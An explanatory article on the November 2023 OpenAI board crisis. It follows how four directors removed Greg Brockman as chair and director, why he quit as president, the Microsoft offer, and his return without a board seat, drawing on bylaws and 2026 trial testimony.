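# Greg Brockman's removal as OpenAI board chair and his resignation, November 2023

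## OpenAI's board and Brockman's place on it before the removal

Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT. In November 2023 he was its president and chaired its board of directors. On 17 November the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Brockman as chair and director, but asked him to stay on as president. Brockman quit the same day and returned within a week, without a board seat. Four directors were able to remove both men because OpenAI had an unusual structure and three other directors had left earlier in the year.

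### The nonprofit and the company under it

Brockman, Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., whose stated aim was AI that benefits all of humanity. In 2019 Altman created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion at that point and had committed $13 billion by late 2023, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 25 people and reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

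In accounts of the crisis, "the board" means the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which OpenAI (2023) described in its statement on Altman's dismissal as the governing body for all of its activities. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), which governed a company in the for-profit structure called Aestas, LLC, the nonprofit's mission came before any duty to earn money, and the company "may never make a profit". Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. The nonprofit had no stock, and only the directors could remove a director.

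### Six directors, down from nine

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were founders and worked for the company. The other three did not work there and are usually called the independent directors. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and adjunct scientist at the Rand Corporation; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

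OpenAI said in its 17 November statement that a majority of its board was independent. This was true of the four-member board that remained after the removals, but independent directors had held only half the seats on the earlier board of six.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The three who left before the removal were Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Hoffman had investments in other AI companies, and Hurd ran for the Republican presidential nomination that summer.

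Zilis's departure came up in court during Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. She had been a director since March 2019 and resigned in March 2023. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) places her departure after Musk launched xAI, a competing company. Altman testified that she resigned shortly before Musk announced xAI, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Altman's order fits the dates better, since Musk did not present xAI to the public until July 2023.

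### Director, chair and president

Brockman held three positions, and the board could remove him from each one separately. The most important, though the least conspicuous, was his seat as a director, which gave him the same single vote as every other director on who ran OpenAI and who sat on the board. He had not held the seat from the beginning. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, was supposed to list every director and officer. It lists Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark as directors and leaves Brockman out.

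The same filing contains the nonprofit's bylaws, in force from 4 January 2016, which do not mention a chair. They provide for a president, a secretary and a treasurer, allow the board to appoint other officers, and have the president preside at board meetings. Nothing in them would let a chair veto a decision or break a tie. Only the president or any two directors could call a special meeting, so a chair could not call one alone.

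OpenAI may have written the post of chair into a later version. A chair usually runs the meetings and shapes the agenda, which is real influence, but it doesn't extend beyond meetings, and the directors could remove a fellow director without holding a meeting.

Brockman's third position, president, was an executive post in the company. It was distinct from the president in the bylaws, who is the nonprofit's chief executive. In *OpenAI leadership team update*, Altman (2022) announced the post in May 2022 as a new role combining Brockman's own coding with company strategy, and added that Brockman was then training OpenAI's main AI systems. The post formally ranked below the chief executive, but in a message to staff that OpenAI published after the crisis, Altman called himself and Brockman "partners in running this company" and said the organisation chart had never quite captured this. The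 role gave Brockman no say in who sat on the board, whatever authority it gave him over engineers and products.

### How four directors could remove two

Under the rule that mattered in November, which is spread across several articles of the bylaws, only the corporation's "members" can elect or remove directors. They can remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The members are the directors themselves. Anyone who joins the board automatically becomes a member and stops being one on leaving it.

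The members can also act by written consent, without a meeting, prior notice or a vote. They can take any action this way that they could take at a meeting, provided that enough of them sign and date the consent and deliver it to the corporation. The number required is the number of votes that would carry the decision if every member attended and voted. Each director has one vote and a majority decides, so on a board of six, four must sign.

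Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made up a majority of the six-member board. They did not need Altman's or Brockman's vote, and they did not have to tell either of them beforehand. The three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could not have acted alone, because three votes out of six is only a tie. They needed Sutskever to vote against his fellow founders, Altman and Brockman.

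At a meeting, three votes could have been enough to remove a director, because four directors made a quorum and a decision needed only a majority of those present. But every director was entitled to at least 48 hours' notice, which would have made the plan harder to keep secret. Acting in writing required one more vote but no notice. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the four directors feared Altman would rally his network against them if he learned of the plan.

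Under the 2016 bylaws, members can remove directors, but only the board can hire or fire officers, including the chief executive. If the board acts in writing, every director must sign. While Brockman was a director, the others would have needed either his signature to fire Altman in writing or a meeting of which he had two days' notice. Once the four had used their power as members to remove both men from the board, they were the only directors left and could fire Altman in writing with their own signatures. Under the 2016 text, anyone who wanted to dismiss Altman without warning Brockman therefore had a procedural reason to remove Brockman too. This is an inference from the bylaws and not evidence of what the four directors intended.

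Relying on this text presents two difficulties. The first is that, under the certificate of incorporation in the same filing, the corporation has no members, which is hard to reconcile with bylaws that make all the directors members. The natural reading is that the certificate rules out only members other than the directors. If there were no members at all, the board acting as a board could not have removed a director in their place, because it may do so only where the certificate permits, and the certificate does not.

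The second difficulty is that the bylaws date from 2016. They cap the board at seven, and OpenAI later had nine directors, so the members had presumably amended at least that article by 2023 and may have amended others. Some evidence from the Musk trial suggests that majority rule survived. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports a comparison of the old and new rules by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. He found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, when OpenAI began to require two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter reporting at second hand, and the comparison concerns the chief executive's job, not a director's seat, but it is consistent with the count of four.

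### The struggle over seats

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that in the months before November, the directors clashed with Altman over how to fill three empty board seats. Because the board was so small, these appointments could also affect who had the votes to remove someone. The 2016 bylaws required a majority of the members at a meeting to elect a director. With all six present, neither the three founders nor the three independent directors could add someone without a vote from the other group.

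Brockman had taken sides in similar disputes before. Zilis had twins while she was a director, and Brockman testified in 2026 that he learned from public reporting that Musk was their father. Other directors wanted her to leave the board, but according to Lopatto's (2026) summary of his testimony, she stayed because Brockman, Altman and Sutskever trusted her.

In the same trial, Brockman testified that he had supported removing Toner, an independent director, from the board. He had also supported either removing D'Angelo, another independent director, or partially recusing him, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with OpenAI's.

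The concern about D'Angelo was that, as a director, he saw confidential plans that the company he ran could use. Partial recusal would have let him keep his seat while excluding him from business related to the competing product. The 2016 bylaws contain no procedure for partial recusal and only require directors to follow whatever conflict-of-interest policy the corporation adopts. Brockman could not have raised his objection before the chatbot launched, but the launch date does not show when he pressed it.

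In Toner's case there is an obvious possible reason, though nothing firmly ties it to Brockman. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she and her co-authors published in October 2023, praised Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, for delaying a product release, and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI's data collection, and Altman phoned Toner to say the paper could cause problems. She called it merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board, which Altman accepted. He then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her and did not feel they agreed about how much damage the paper had done.

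According to people whom the Honolulu Star-Advertiser describes as having knowledge of the conversations, Altman then called other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When directors put this to McCauley, she called it "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. McCauley's opinion mattered because removing Toner took four votes, and the three founders had only three even if Sutskever went along, which was doubtful, since he and Altman had fallen out that month. Some directors concluded that Altman was playing them off against each other.

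Brockman does not appear in that account of the October quarrel, so it does not show that the paper was his reason for wanting Toner gone, or that he joined in Altman's calls. His testimony is good evidence of his own position, because he had little to gain in 2026 from volunteering that he had wanted two fellow directors out. It is much weaker evidence of how seriously anyone else took the idea. Both directors were still on the board on 17 November.

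The table shows how the November 2023 vote would have come out under the majority rule with several possible boards. It assumes that Altman and Brockman would have opposed their own removal, that any directors outside the group of four would have sided with them, and that a removed director's seat would have stayed empty.

| Board | Directors | Votes needed to remove a director | Votes available from Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner |
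|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 5 | 4 (one short) |
| November 2023 | 6 | 4 | 4 (enough) |
| November 2023, one empty seat filled | 7 | 4 | 4 (enough) |
| November 2023, two empty seats filled | 8 | 5 | 4 (one short) |
| Toner removed | 5 | 3 | 3 (enough) |
| Toner and D'Angelo removed | 4 | 3 | 2 (one short) |

Removing both Toner and D'Angelo would have protected Altman and Brockman, because Sutskever and McCauley would then have needed a third vote, and only Altman's and Brockman's own would have been left. Removing Toner alone would not have been enough. It would not have helped for D'Angelo to recuse himself only from chatbot business, since he could still have signed a consent to remove a director.

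## How the board removed Brockman and why Brockman quit

Four directors, a majority of the board, acted in secret. On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Field (2026) reports this in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, an article for The Verge that draws on testimony and exhibits from the Musk trial. Altman attended a summit of chief executives in San Francisco for part of that Thursday. Brockman learned of the decision shortly after noon the next day.

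### Thursday and Friday in Pacific time

Most of the times for Friday's events come from a timeline Brockman posted on X that night, which Axios reprinted in full in *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*. He gave no time zone, but presumably meant Pacific time, since OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

Press reports are the best evidence for Brockman's resignation. Fortune published a Bloomberg report by Giles (2023), *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*, at 8:22 pm Eastern time, so Brockman had quit by 5:22 pm in California. The timeline came later, on Friday night, according to the Associated Press report by O'Brien (2023), *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*.

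| Pacific time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November, hour unknown | Four directors sign the document on Altman and Murati | Field |
| Thursday night | Sutskever texts Altman, asking to talk at noon on Friday; Murati learns of the decision | Brockman's timeline, in Axios |
| Friday 17 November, 12:00 pm | Altman joins a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever tells him that the board is firing him | Brockman's timeline |
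| 12:19 pm | Sutskever texts Brockman, asking for a quick call | Brockman's timeline |
| 12:23 pm | Sutskever sends Brockman a video link; on the call Brockman learns of Altman's firing and his own removal | Brockman's timeline |
| "Around the same time" | OpenAI publishes its announcement | Brockman's timeline |
| Shortly afterwards | The rest of the management team finds out | Brockman's timeline |
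| By 5:22 pm | Brockman resigns in a message to staff and posts it on X | Giles |
| Friday night | Brockman posts the timeline on X | O'Brien |

Brockman had first-hand knowledge of the board's actions only from 12:19 onwards. His account of the noon call presumably came from Altman, who endorsed the timeline by reposting it.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he sent the Altman memo, his 52-page criticism of Altman, only to the independent directors because only they were in the discussions. He kept it from Altman because he felt that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". This explains Altman's exclusion better than Brockman's, unless the four assumed that Brockman would warn Altman.

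### When Brockman lost his seat

Field mentions two decisions in the document of 16 November, Altman's dismissal and Murati's appointment. This is weak evidence that the document did not cover Brockman, because Field was writing about Murati and had no need to list everything the directors had signed. She writes that the four signed "unanimously". That may be literally true if the 2016 bylaws still applied, since they required every director to sign a written dismissal. In that case, the four must have removed Altman and Brockman as directors first, either in the same document or in an earlier one.

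The four seem more likely to have removed Brockman by written consent, on Thursday or Friday morning before Sutskever called him, than by a vote at a meeting. The most likely meeting would have been the noon call on Friday, but Altman had received less than a day's notice of it instead of the required 48 hours, and Brockman had received none, so Brockman could have challenged any vote taken there.

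Whether they did so in the document Field describes is unknown. Brockman said he "was being removed", which could describe a decision the directors had just made or one they were about to complete. His removal was complete by the time OpenAI published its announcement, which lists the four as the only directors.

### The eight-minute call

Brockman said at the Musk trial that the call had lasted eight minutes and that nobody had given him a reason for his removal, according to The Verge's *The blip* (2026). He said this on his second day of testimony, which Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) dates to 5 May 2026.

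If the call began as soon as Sutskever sent the link, it ended at about 12:31. OpenAI dated its announcement but gave no time, and Brockman's phrase "around the same time" is too vague to show whether the announcement went out while he was still on the call or after it ended.

Brockman had very little warning either way. Even Altman, whom the board was firing outright, had more notice than Brockman, whom it wanted to keep. Altman had known since noon, when Sutskever also told him that the news would go out very soon. A person familiar with the situation told Axios that Microsoft, OpenAI's most significant partner, learned of Altman's removal only a minute before the public, which gave it less notice than either man.

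OpenAI's public assurance that Brockman would stay is good evidence that the board intended to keep him, but not that he had agreed to stay. OpenAI published it when he had had almost no time to consider whether he would. In his account, he learned on the call that he would keep his role, and he doesn't mention anyone asking whether he wanted to.

### "Stepping down as chairman"

In the announcement's only sentence about Brockman, OpenAI said he would be "stepping down as chairman of the board" as part of the transition and would remain in his role at the company, "reporting to the CEO". That night, Brockman said the board was removing him as a director while telling him he was "vital to the company".

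The two versions differ most on Brockman's board seat. OpenAI wrote that Altman would leave the board, but did not say the same of Brockman. This omission matters because Brockman's vote came with his seat, not with the post of chair. A chair can step down and remain a director, and OpenAI's sentence about Brockman, read alone, would lead a reader to think he had done so. The reader would have to notice that his name was missing from the list of remaining directors elsewhere in the announcement to learn otherwise. Giles and O'Brien both repeated OpenAI's wording when they first described the change, although O'Brien also reported Brockman's statement that he had lost his seat.

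"Stepping down" was also inaccurate because it suggests a choice, and Brockman heard about the change only after others had decided on it. Companies often use the phrase as a courtesy when they remove someone. Employees put it more bluntly in a letter to the board a few days later, accusing it of having "removed Greg Brockman from the board".

Brockman is the only source for the claim that he was called "vital". In its announcement, OpenAI thanked Altman for helping to found and build the company and praised Murati at length, but said nothing similar about Brockman. His claim is still plausible because the board publicly kept him on as president.

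However, the job OpenAI offered Brockman had changed. As president, he had ranked below Altman, the chief executive, who regarded him as a partner in running the company. Now he would report to Murati, who already led research, product and safety, according to the announcement. OpenAI did not explain what the president would still run.

OpenAI also gave no reason for removing Brockman as chair. The reason it gave for firing Altman, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, applied only to Altman. This is consistent with Brockman's testimony that he received no explanation on the call, though the directors may still have had a reason.

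OpenAI said Altman's departure followed a "deliberative review process". In 2025, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever about the process that led to the removal of "Sam and Greg" from the board. He answered that it "was rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters.

Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible until enough directors had left. So, at least in Altman's case, the haste was in how the board carried out the decision. Sutskever's answer did not cover Brockman.

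### Brockman's two messages

Brockman addressed his resignation message to OpenAI's staff and then posted a copy on X. He said he was proud of what they had built since starting in his apartment eight years earlier, then wrote, "But based on today's news, I quit." He wished his colleagues well and said he still believed in the mission of creating safe artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) for the benefit of humanity.

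In his resignation message, Brockman did not name Altman or the board, or mention losing his board seat. "Today's news" could mean Altman's firing, Brockman's removal or both. He did not directly accuse anyone or ask anyone to follow him.

The timeline is more pointed. Brockman wrote it on behalf of himself and Altman, opened by calling them both "shocked and saddened" by the board's decision, and added that they were still trying to work out what had happened. In his account, Sutskever arranged both calls and told Altman he was being fired. This fits Sutskever's later testimony that he had thought termination appropriate and had written the memo supporting it.

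Brockman did not mention his resignation or his reasons for it in the timeline, and he left out the earlier disputes among the directors. A reader in 2023 could easily have concluded that the board had removed, without warning, a chair who had no disagreement with it. Brockman may well have been shocked on 17 November, but he had previously questioned whether two of the four directors who removed him, Toner and D'Angelo, should be on the board.

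Brockman's statement about Murati needs the most qualification. He wrote that, as far as he and Altman knew, the management team found out after the call, except for Murati, who "found out the night prior". She may well have learned of the decision itself that night, since the directors named her interim chief executive in the document they signed on Thursday.

Brockman's timeline presented Murati as someone who heard the news of Altman's firing a few hours early, but she had known about the complaints for much longer. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from her. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the decision to fire Altman, and that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Brockman therefore had little chance of learning about her role on the night he wrote the timeline.

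### Solidarity and Brockman's own grievance

*Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), an article on the crisis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, calls Brockman the "board chairman who had resigned in solidarity with Altman". This is wrong about his post, because the board had already removed him as chair and he resigned as president.

Solidarity with Altman is a reasonable guess at Brockman's motive for quitting, though he didn't use the word in either message. The best evidence for it is that he wrote the timeline with Altman and testified in 2026 that he had expected to start a new AI company with him. He also gave up a job that the board wanted him to keep.

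Brockman also had his own reasons to leave. Within a few minutes, he had lost his vote on the board and his role as chair, without an explanation, and been given a new boss. An executive in that situation might have quit even if Altman had kept his job.

Brockman explained his reasons most fully in his testimony. "The board's actions felt wrong to me," he said. "Wrongly conceived, wrongly executed." "Wrongly executed" refers to how the directors acted, and the short call in which they gave no reason is an obvious example. That criticism applies to Brockman's own treatment at least as much as to Altman's.

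"Wrongly conceived" goes further, because it means a better procedure would not have satisfied him. He must have objected to this particular decision rather than to directors ever removing one another, given his position on Toner. He, Sutskever and Altman had also considered voting Musk off the board years earlier, during the dispute over creating a for-profit company, according to WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*. Brockman and Sutskever decided against it because it felt "wrong". In 2023 Brockman spoke of the board's "actions", without separating Altman's firing from his own removal.

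Brockman's testimony is limited evidence of what he was thinking that Friday. He gave it two and a half years later, as a defendant and as president of OpenAI, which Altman again led. Piedmont Exedra, a local news outlet, reports that OpenAI's own lawyer, Eddy, was questioning him that day. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him, Molo pointed out that Sutskever had criticised Brockman as a manager in a memo shortly before the board removed him, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. Molo was suggesting a reason for the removal, not for Brockman's resignation.

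Brockman's testimony is at least consistent with what he wrote at the time, since in both he objected to the day's events as a whole. Loyalty to Altman was very probably part of his motive, but nothing he wrote that night, or is reported to have said in court, shows that he would have resigned out of loyalty alone if he had kept his own board seat.

Three senior researchers also resigned that Friday: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's director of research; Szymon Sidor, a long-serving researcher; and Aleksander Mądry, who led the team assessing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Brockman testified that several people quit alongside him and began planning the new company with him. At least one of the three, Pachocki, had been drawn into the conflict before the board acted. Sutskever had accused Altman in the Altman memo of pitting "Jakub" against him. Sutskever also testified that Altman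 had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

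## The Microsoft offer and Brockman's return to OpenAI

Brockman quit on Friday 17 November 2023, expecting to start a new AI company with Altman. Microsoft then offered jobs to the two men and their colleagues, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them there. By the following Wednesday, Brockman was returning to OpenAI as its president.

### The plan for a new company

Most of the evidence for the new company comes from Brockman, including his testimony at the Musk trial, which Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026). About two weeks before he testified, he discussed the same weekend in a podcast interview, The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026). According to the show's notes, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the project was called "Phoenix" and was designed at Altman's house on the morning after the firing.

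Phoenix appears in the notes as a "backup" company. If that was Brockman's own word, returning to OpenAI was already the first choice on Saturday morning, less than a day after he quit. But his testimony suggests that he expected to go ahead with the new company and ended up returning instead. He may have changed his mind overnight, or the word may have been chosen in hindsight.

Microsoft executives took the threat seriously. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told colleagues in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. The email is among more than 200 court documents reviewed by GeekWire, a technology news site. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he worried about a mass departure, especially once Brockman decided to leave with Altman. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft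 CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he wanted to hire both men and to stop them from founding a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Brockman's resignation therefore added to the pressure on OpenAI before any employee had signed a letter.

### Microsoft prepares a subsidiary

Microsoft seems to have had a little more warning than the one minute Axios reported at the time. According to GeekWire, Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman.

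Nadella also phoned Brockman to ask whether something terrible had happened, and Brockman said no. Nadella was presumably asking about misconduct that would have made Altman impossible to hire. According to Lopatto and Field's summary of Brockman's testimony, which does not date the call, founding a start-up inside Microsoft then also became an option.

At 7:42 am Pacific time on Saturday, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence"), and were ready to file them when the Washington secretary of state's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

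The part of Smith's message that GeekWire quotes does not mention Brockman. But Nadella testified in 2026 that the subsidiary could hire Altman, Brockman and potentially a large number of employees if they decided to leave OpenAI, according to The American Bazaar, which describes this as a backup plan.

Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, as Nadella confirmed in a deposition. The money would have matched employees' pay and unvested equity, the stakes in OpenAI they had been promised but did not yet own. The total averages roughly $32 million per person for 770 employees.

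### The talks of 19 November and Emmett Shear

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate a return, with Nadella mediating. Press reports from that weekend say the directors had agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and let Altman back, but then missed a deadline to do so. Three OpenAI executives, Murati, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, were pushing for a new board. Investors, including Thrive Capital, also wanted Altman back and had prepared a list of possible directors.

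Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged over 14 hours from early Sunday evening, which are the best record of how the talks failed. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". By then Murati had rehired Altman, or believed she had, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. When Altman asked to join the directors' meeting, she said they didn't want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help.

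Murati then reported that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and had chosen a "rando twitch guy", Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. DW's *Ousted OpenAI chief Sam Altman to join Microsoft* cites a report by The Information that Sutskever told OpenAI's staff about the appointment on Sunday. Field places Altman and Murati's exchange at around 2:30 am on Monday. That cannot be Pacific time, because Nadella had publicly welcomed Shear before midnight.

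Shear's appointment meant that Altman and Brockman had nothing to return to for the moment. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

### What Microsoft announced

At 11:53 pm Pacific time on Sunday, Nadella (2023) wrote on X that Altman and Brockman "will be joining Microsoft", along with some of their colleagues, to run a new group for advanced AI research. Altman shared the news, writing "the mission continues" (CRN, *OpenAI’s Former CEO Joins Microsoft To Continue AI ‘Mission’*, 2023). Brockman posted that the group would build something new. He listed its first leaders as Altman, himself and the three researchers who had resigned on Friday: Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry.

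Reporters treated the move as settled. Within an hour, Robison (2023) had reported it as a hire in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Later that morning, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that the two men "now work for Microsoft".

Brockman and the others on Nadella's list almost certainly never joined Microsoft. Nadella had used the future tense, and no contract, start date or record of work at Microsoft has come to light for any of them. On Saturday night, the subsidiary that was supposed to employ them existed only as papers to be filed when an office opened, and there is no sign that Microsoft filed them.

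Altman committed to some extent to joining Microsoft. On Tuesday night he wrote that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening", a message Microsoft reproduced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023). But he was still negotiating with OpenAI's board on Monday and Tuesday. In a message to staff that OpenAI published the following week, he thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

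Altman and Brockman had publicly accepted Microsoft's offer, but both they and Microsoft hoped not to need it. In his deposition, Nadella called the move "definitely not my preferred thing" and said that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors.

### The employee letter

An employee who resigned alone would have given up unvested equity and left a team behind, with no assurance that colleagues would end up at the same company. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk. Staff could move together to an employer that was prepared to match what they were owed, and work for the same two leaders. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, so employees could plausibly have continued their work there. On Monday morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, so that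 OpenAI would not "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

The employee letter of Monday 20 November relied on the offer. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", the signatories wrote, and they said they would take those positions "imminently" unless every current director resigned. They also called for Altman and Brockman to return, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith, being willing to destroy the company and producing no evidence against Altman.

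The letter's signatories objected to "the process" by which the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director, saying it had put their work at risk and undermined the company. They described the two decisions separately, which is more accurate than Hetzner and Ivanova's paraphrase, in which the board fired both men. They did not argue that Brockman in particular deserved a board seat.

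The number of signatures grew quickly. In an article published at 7:45 am Pacific time on Monday, Hetzner and Ivanova counted more than 500 signatures out of 700 employees. A later count was 745 out of 770, or about 97 percent, and Field puts the final number above 750.

Murati's name came first on the letter, although the board had made her interim chief executive three days earlier. Before the board received it, Altman asked Murati in their overnight texts whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Field's account of those texts does not indicate that Brockman helped write the letter or decide when to send it.

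So many signatures are strong evidence that staff wanted the directors gone, but weaker evidence of loyalty to Brockman, because employees could not sign in support of Altman without also supporting Brockman. Employees also had money at stake, since Altman's removal had endangered a planned share sale, led by Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. No one found out how many signatories would have moved to Microsoft.

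### Sutskever changes sides

On Monday Sutskever, himself a board member, signed the letter demanding that the board resign. In a separate post he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He did not mention Brockman, whose removal was one of those actions.

At the Musk trial, Sutskever said he reversed his position because he feared the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). His reason concerned the consequences of the firing, so it did not require him to withdraw anything he had written about Altman or Brockman in his memos.

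After Sutskever signed, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes, enough under the 2016 bylaws to remove him as well. But almost nobody at OpenAI was willing to work under them, and now Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and the only one of the four directors who worked there, had said he was unwilling too.

People on Altman's side saw the change at once. Early on Monday, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?" She said it seemed so, citing Sutskever's signature. The notes to Brockman's 2026 interview likewise describe Sutskever's post as the moment that changed everything. The directors still held out for another day.

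### Who negotiated the return

On Tuesday 21 November the argument was about who would sit on the new board. Shear was talking to the remaining directors, while Altman ran names past Microsoft executives in a text thread quoted by GeekWire. Microsoft had no seat or vote on the board, but its executives answered as if they had a veto. Nadella replied "No" to one candidate, and Scott replied "Strong strong no" to another.

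Nadella may have been referring to Brockman when he asked Altman in the thread about the board, which at that point was planned to have five members. He asked whether it was still Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, plus one other person "and you three", without naming the three. Altman was presumably one of them, and Brockman is an obvious candidate for another. If so, both founders still hoped on Tuesday to get their seats back, and gave them up within hours. The names could equally have been different, as Altman replied that every place except Summers's was "still up in air".

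Altman then proposed a three-member board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's firing. Smith objected that this left Altman's future in the hands of Summers, whom he called "so mercurial". Altman answered that he would accept it to "save this".

Brockman does not appear in the messages in which Altman, Murati and Microsoft's executives bargained over the details. He spoke to Nadella by phone, attended Sunday's talks and publicly named the leaders of the Microsoft team. On Tuesday night, Nadella said that he, Altman and Brockman had talked and agreed that the two founders had "a key role to play" at OpenAI, so Brockman was at least consulted on the outcome. He may well have done more, since people in the same house or office rarely need to text each other. But in the documents,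 Altman sets the terms, with help from Murati inside the company and Microsoft outside it.

### The terms of return

OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday, California time. Altman would be chief executive again and Brockman would return as president, but neither would sit on the interim board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. An independent inquiry into the crisis, which became the WilmerHale review, would follow. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates the formal reinstatement to 29 November.

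As the table shows, Brockman's final position was close to what the board had wanted on 17 November. He returned as president, the job he had resigned from, but did not regain the board seat or chairmanship that the directors had taken from him.

| | Before 17 November | The board's plan on 17 November | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman a director | Yes | No | No |
| Brockman chair | Yes | No | No |
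| Brockman president | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chief executive | Altman | Murati (interim) | Altman |

When Brockman returned, Altman was in charge again. Of the four directors who had removed Brockman, only D'Angelo remained on the board.

In his message to staff of 29 November, Altman called Brockman a partner in running the company and promised that the organisation chart would eventually show this. He also thanked Brockman for how he had handled the week. In the message, which OpenAI published, Altman set out three priorities and named the people who would work on each: Murati on research, three other executives on products and customers, and the new directors on governance. He did not list Brockman under any of them. The partnership was a statement of trust between the two men and gave Brockman no defined duties or vote on the board.

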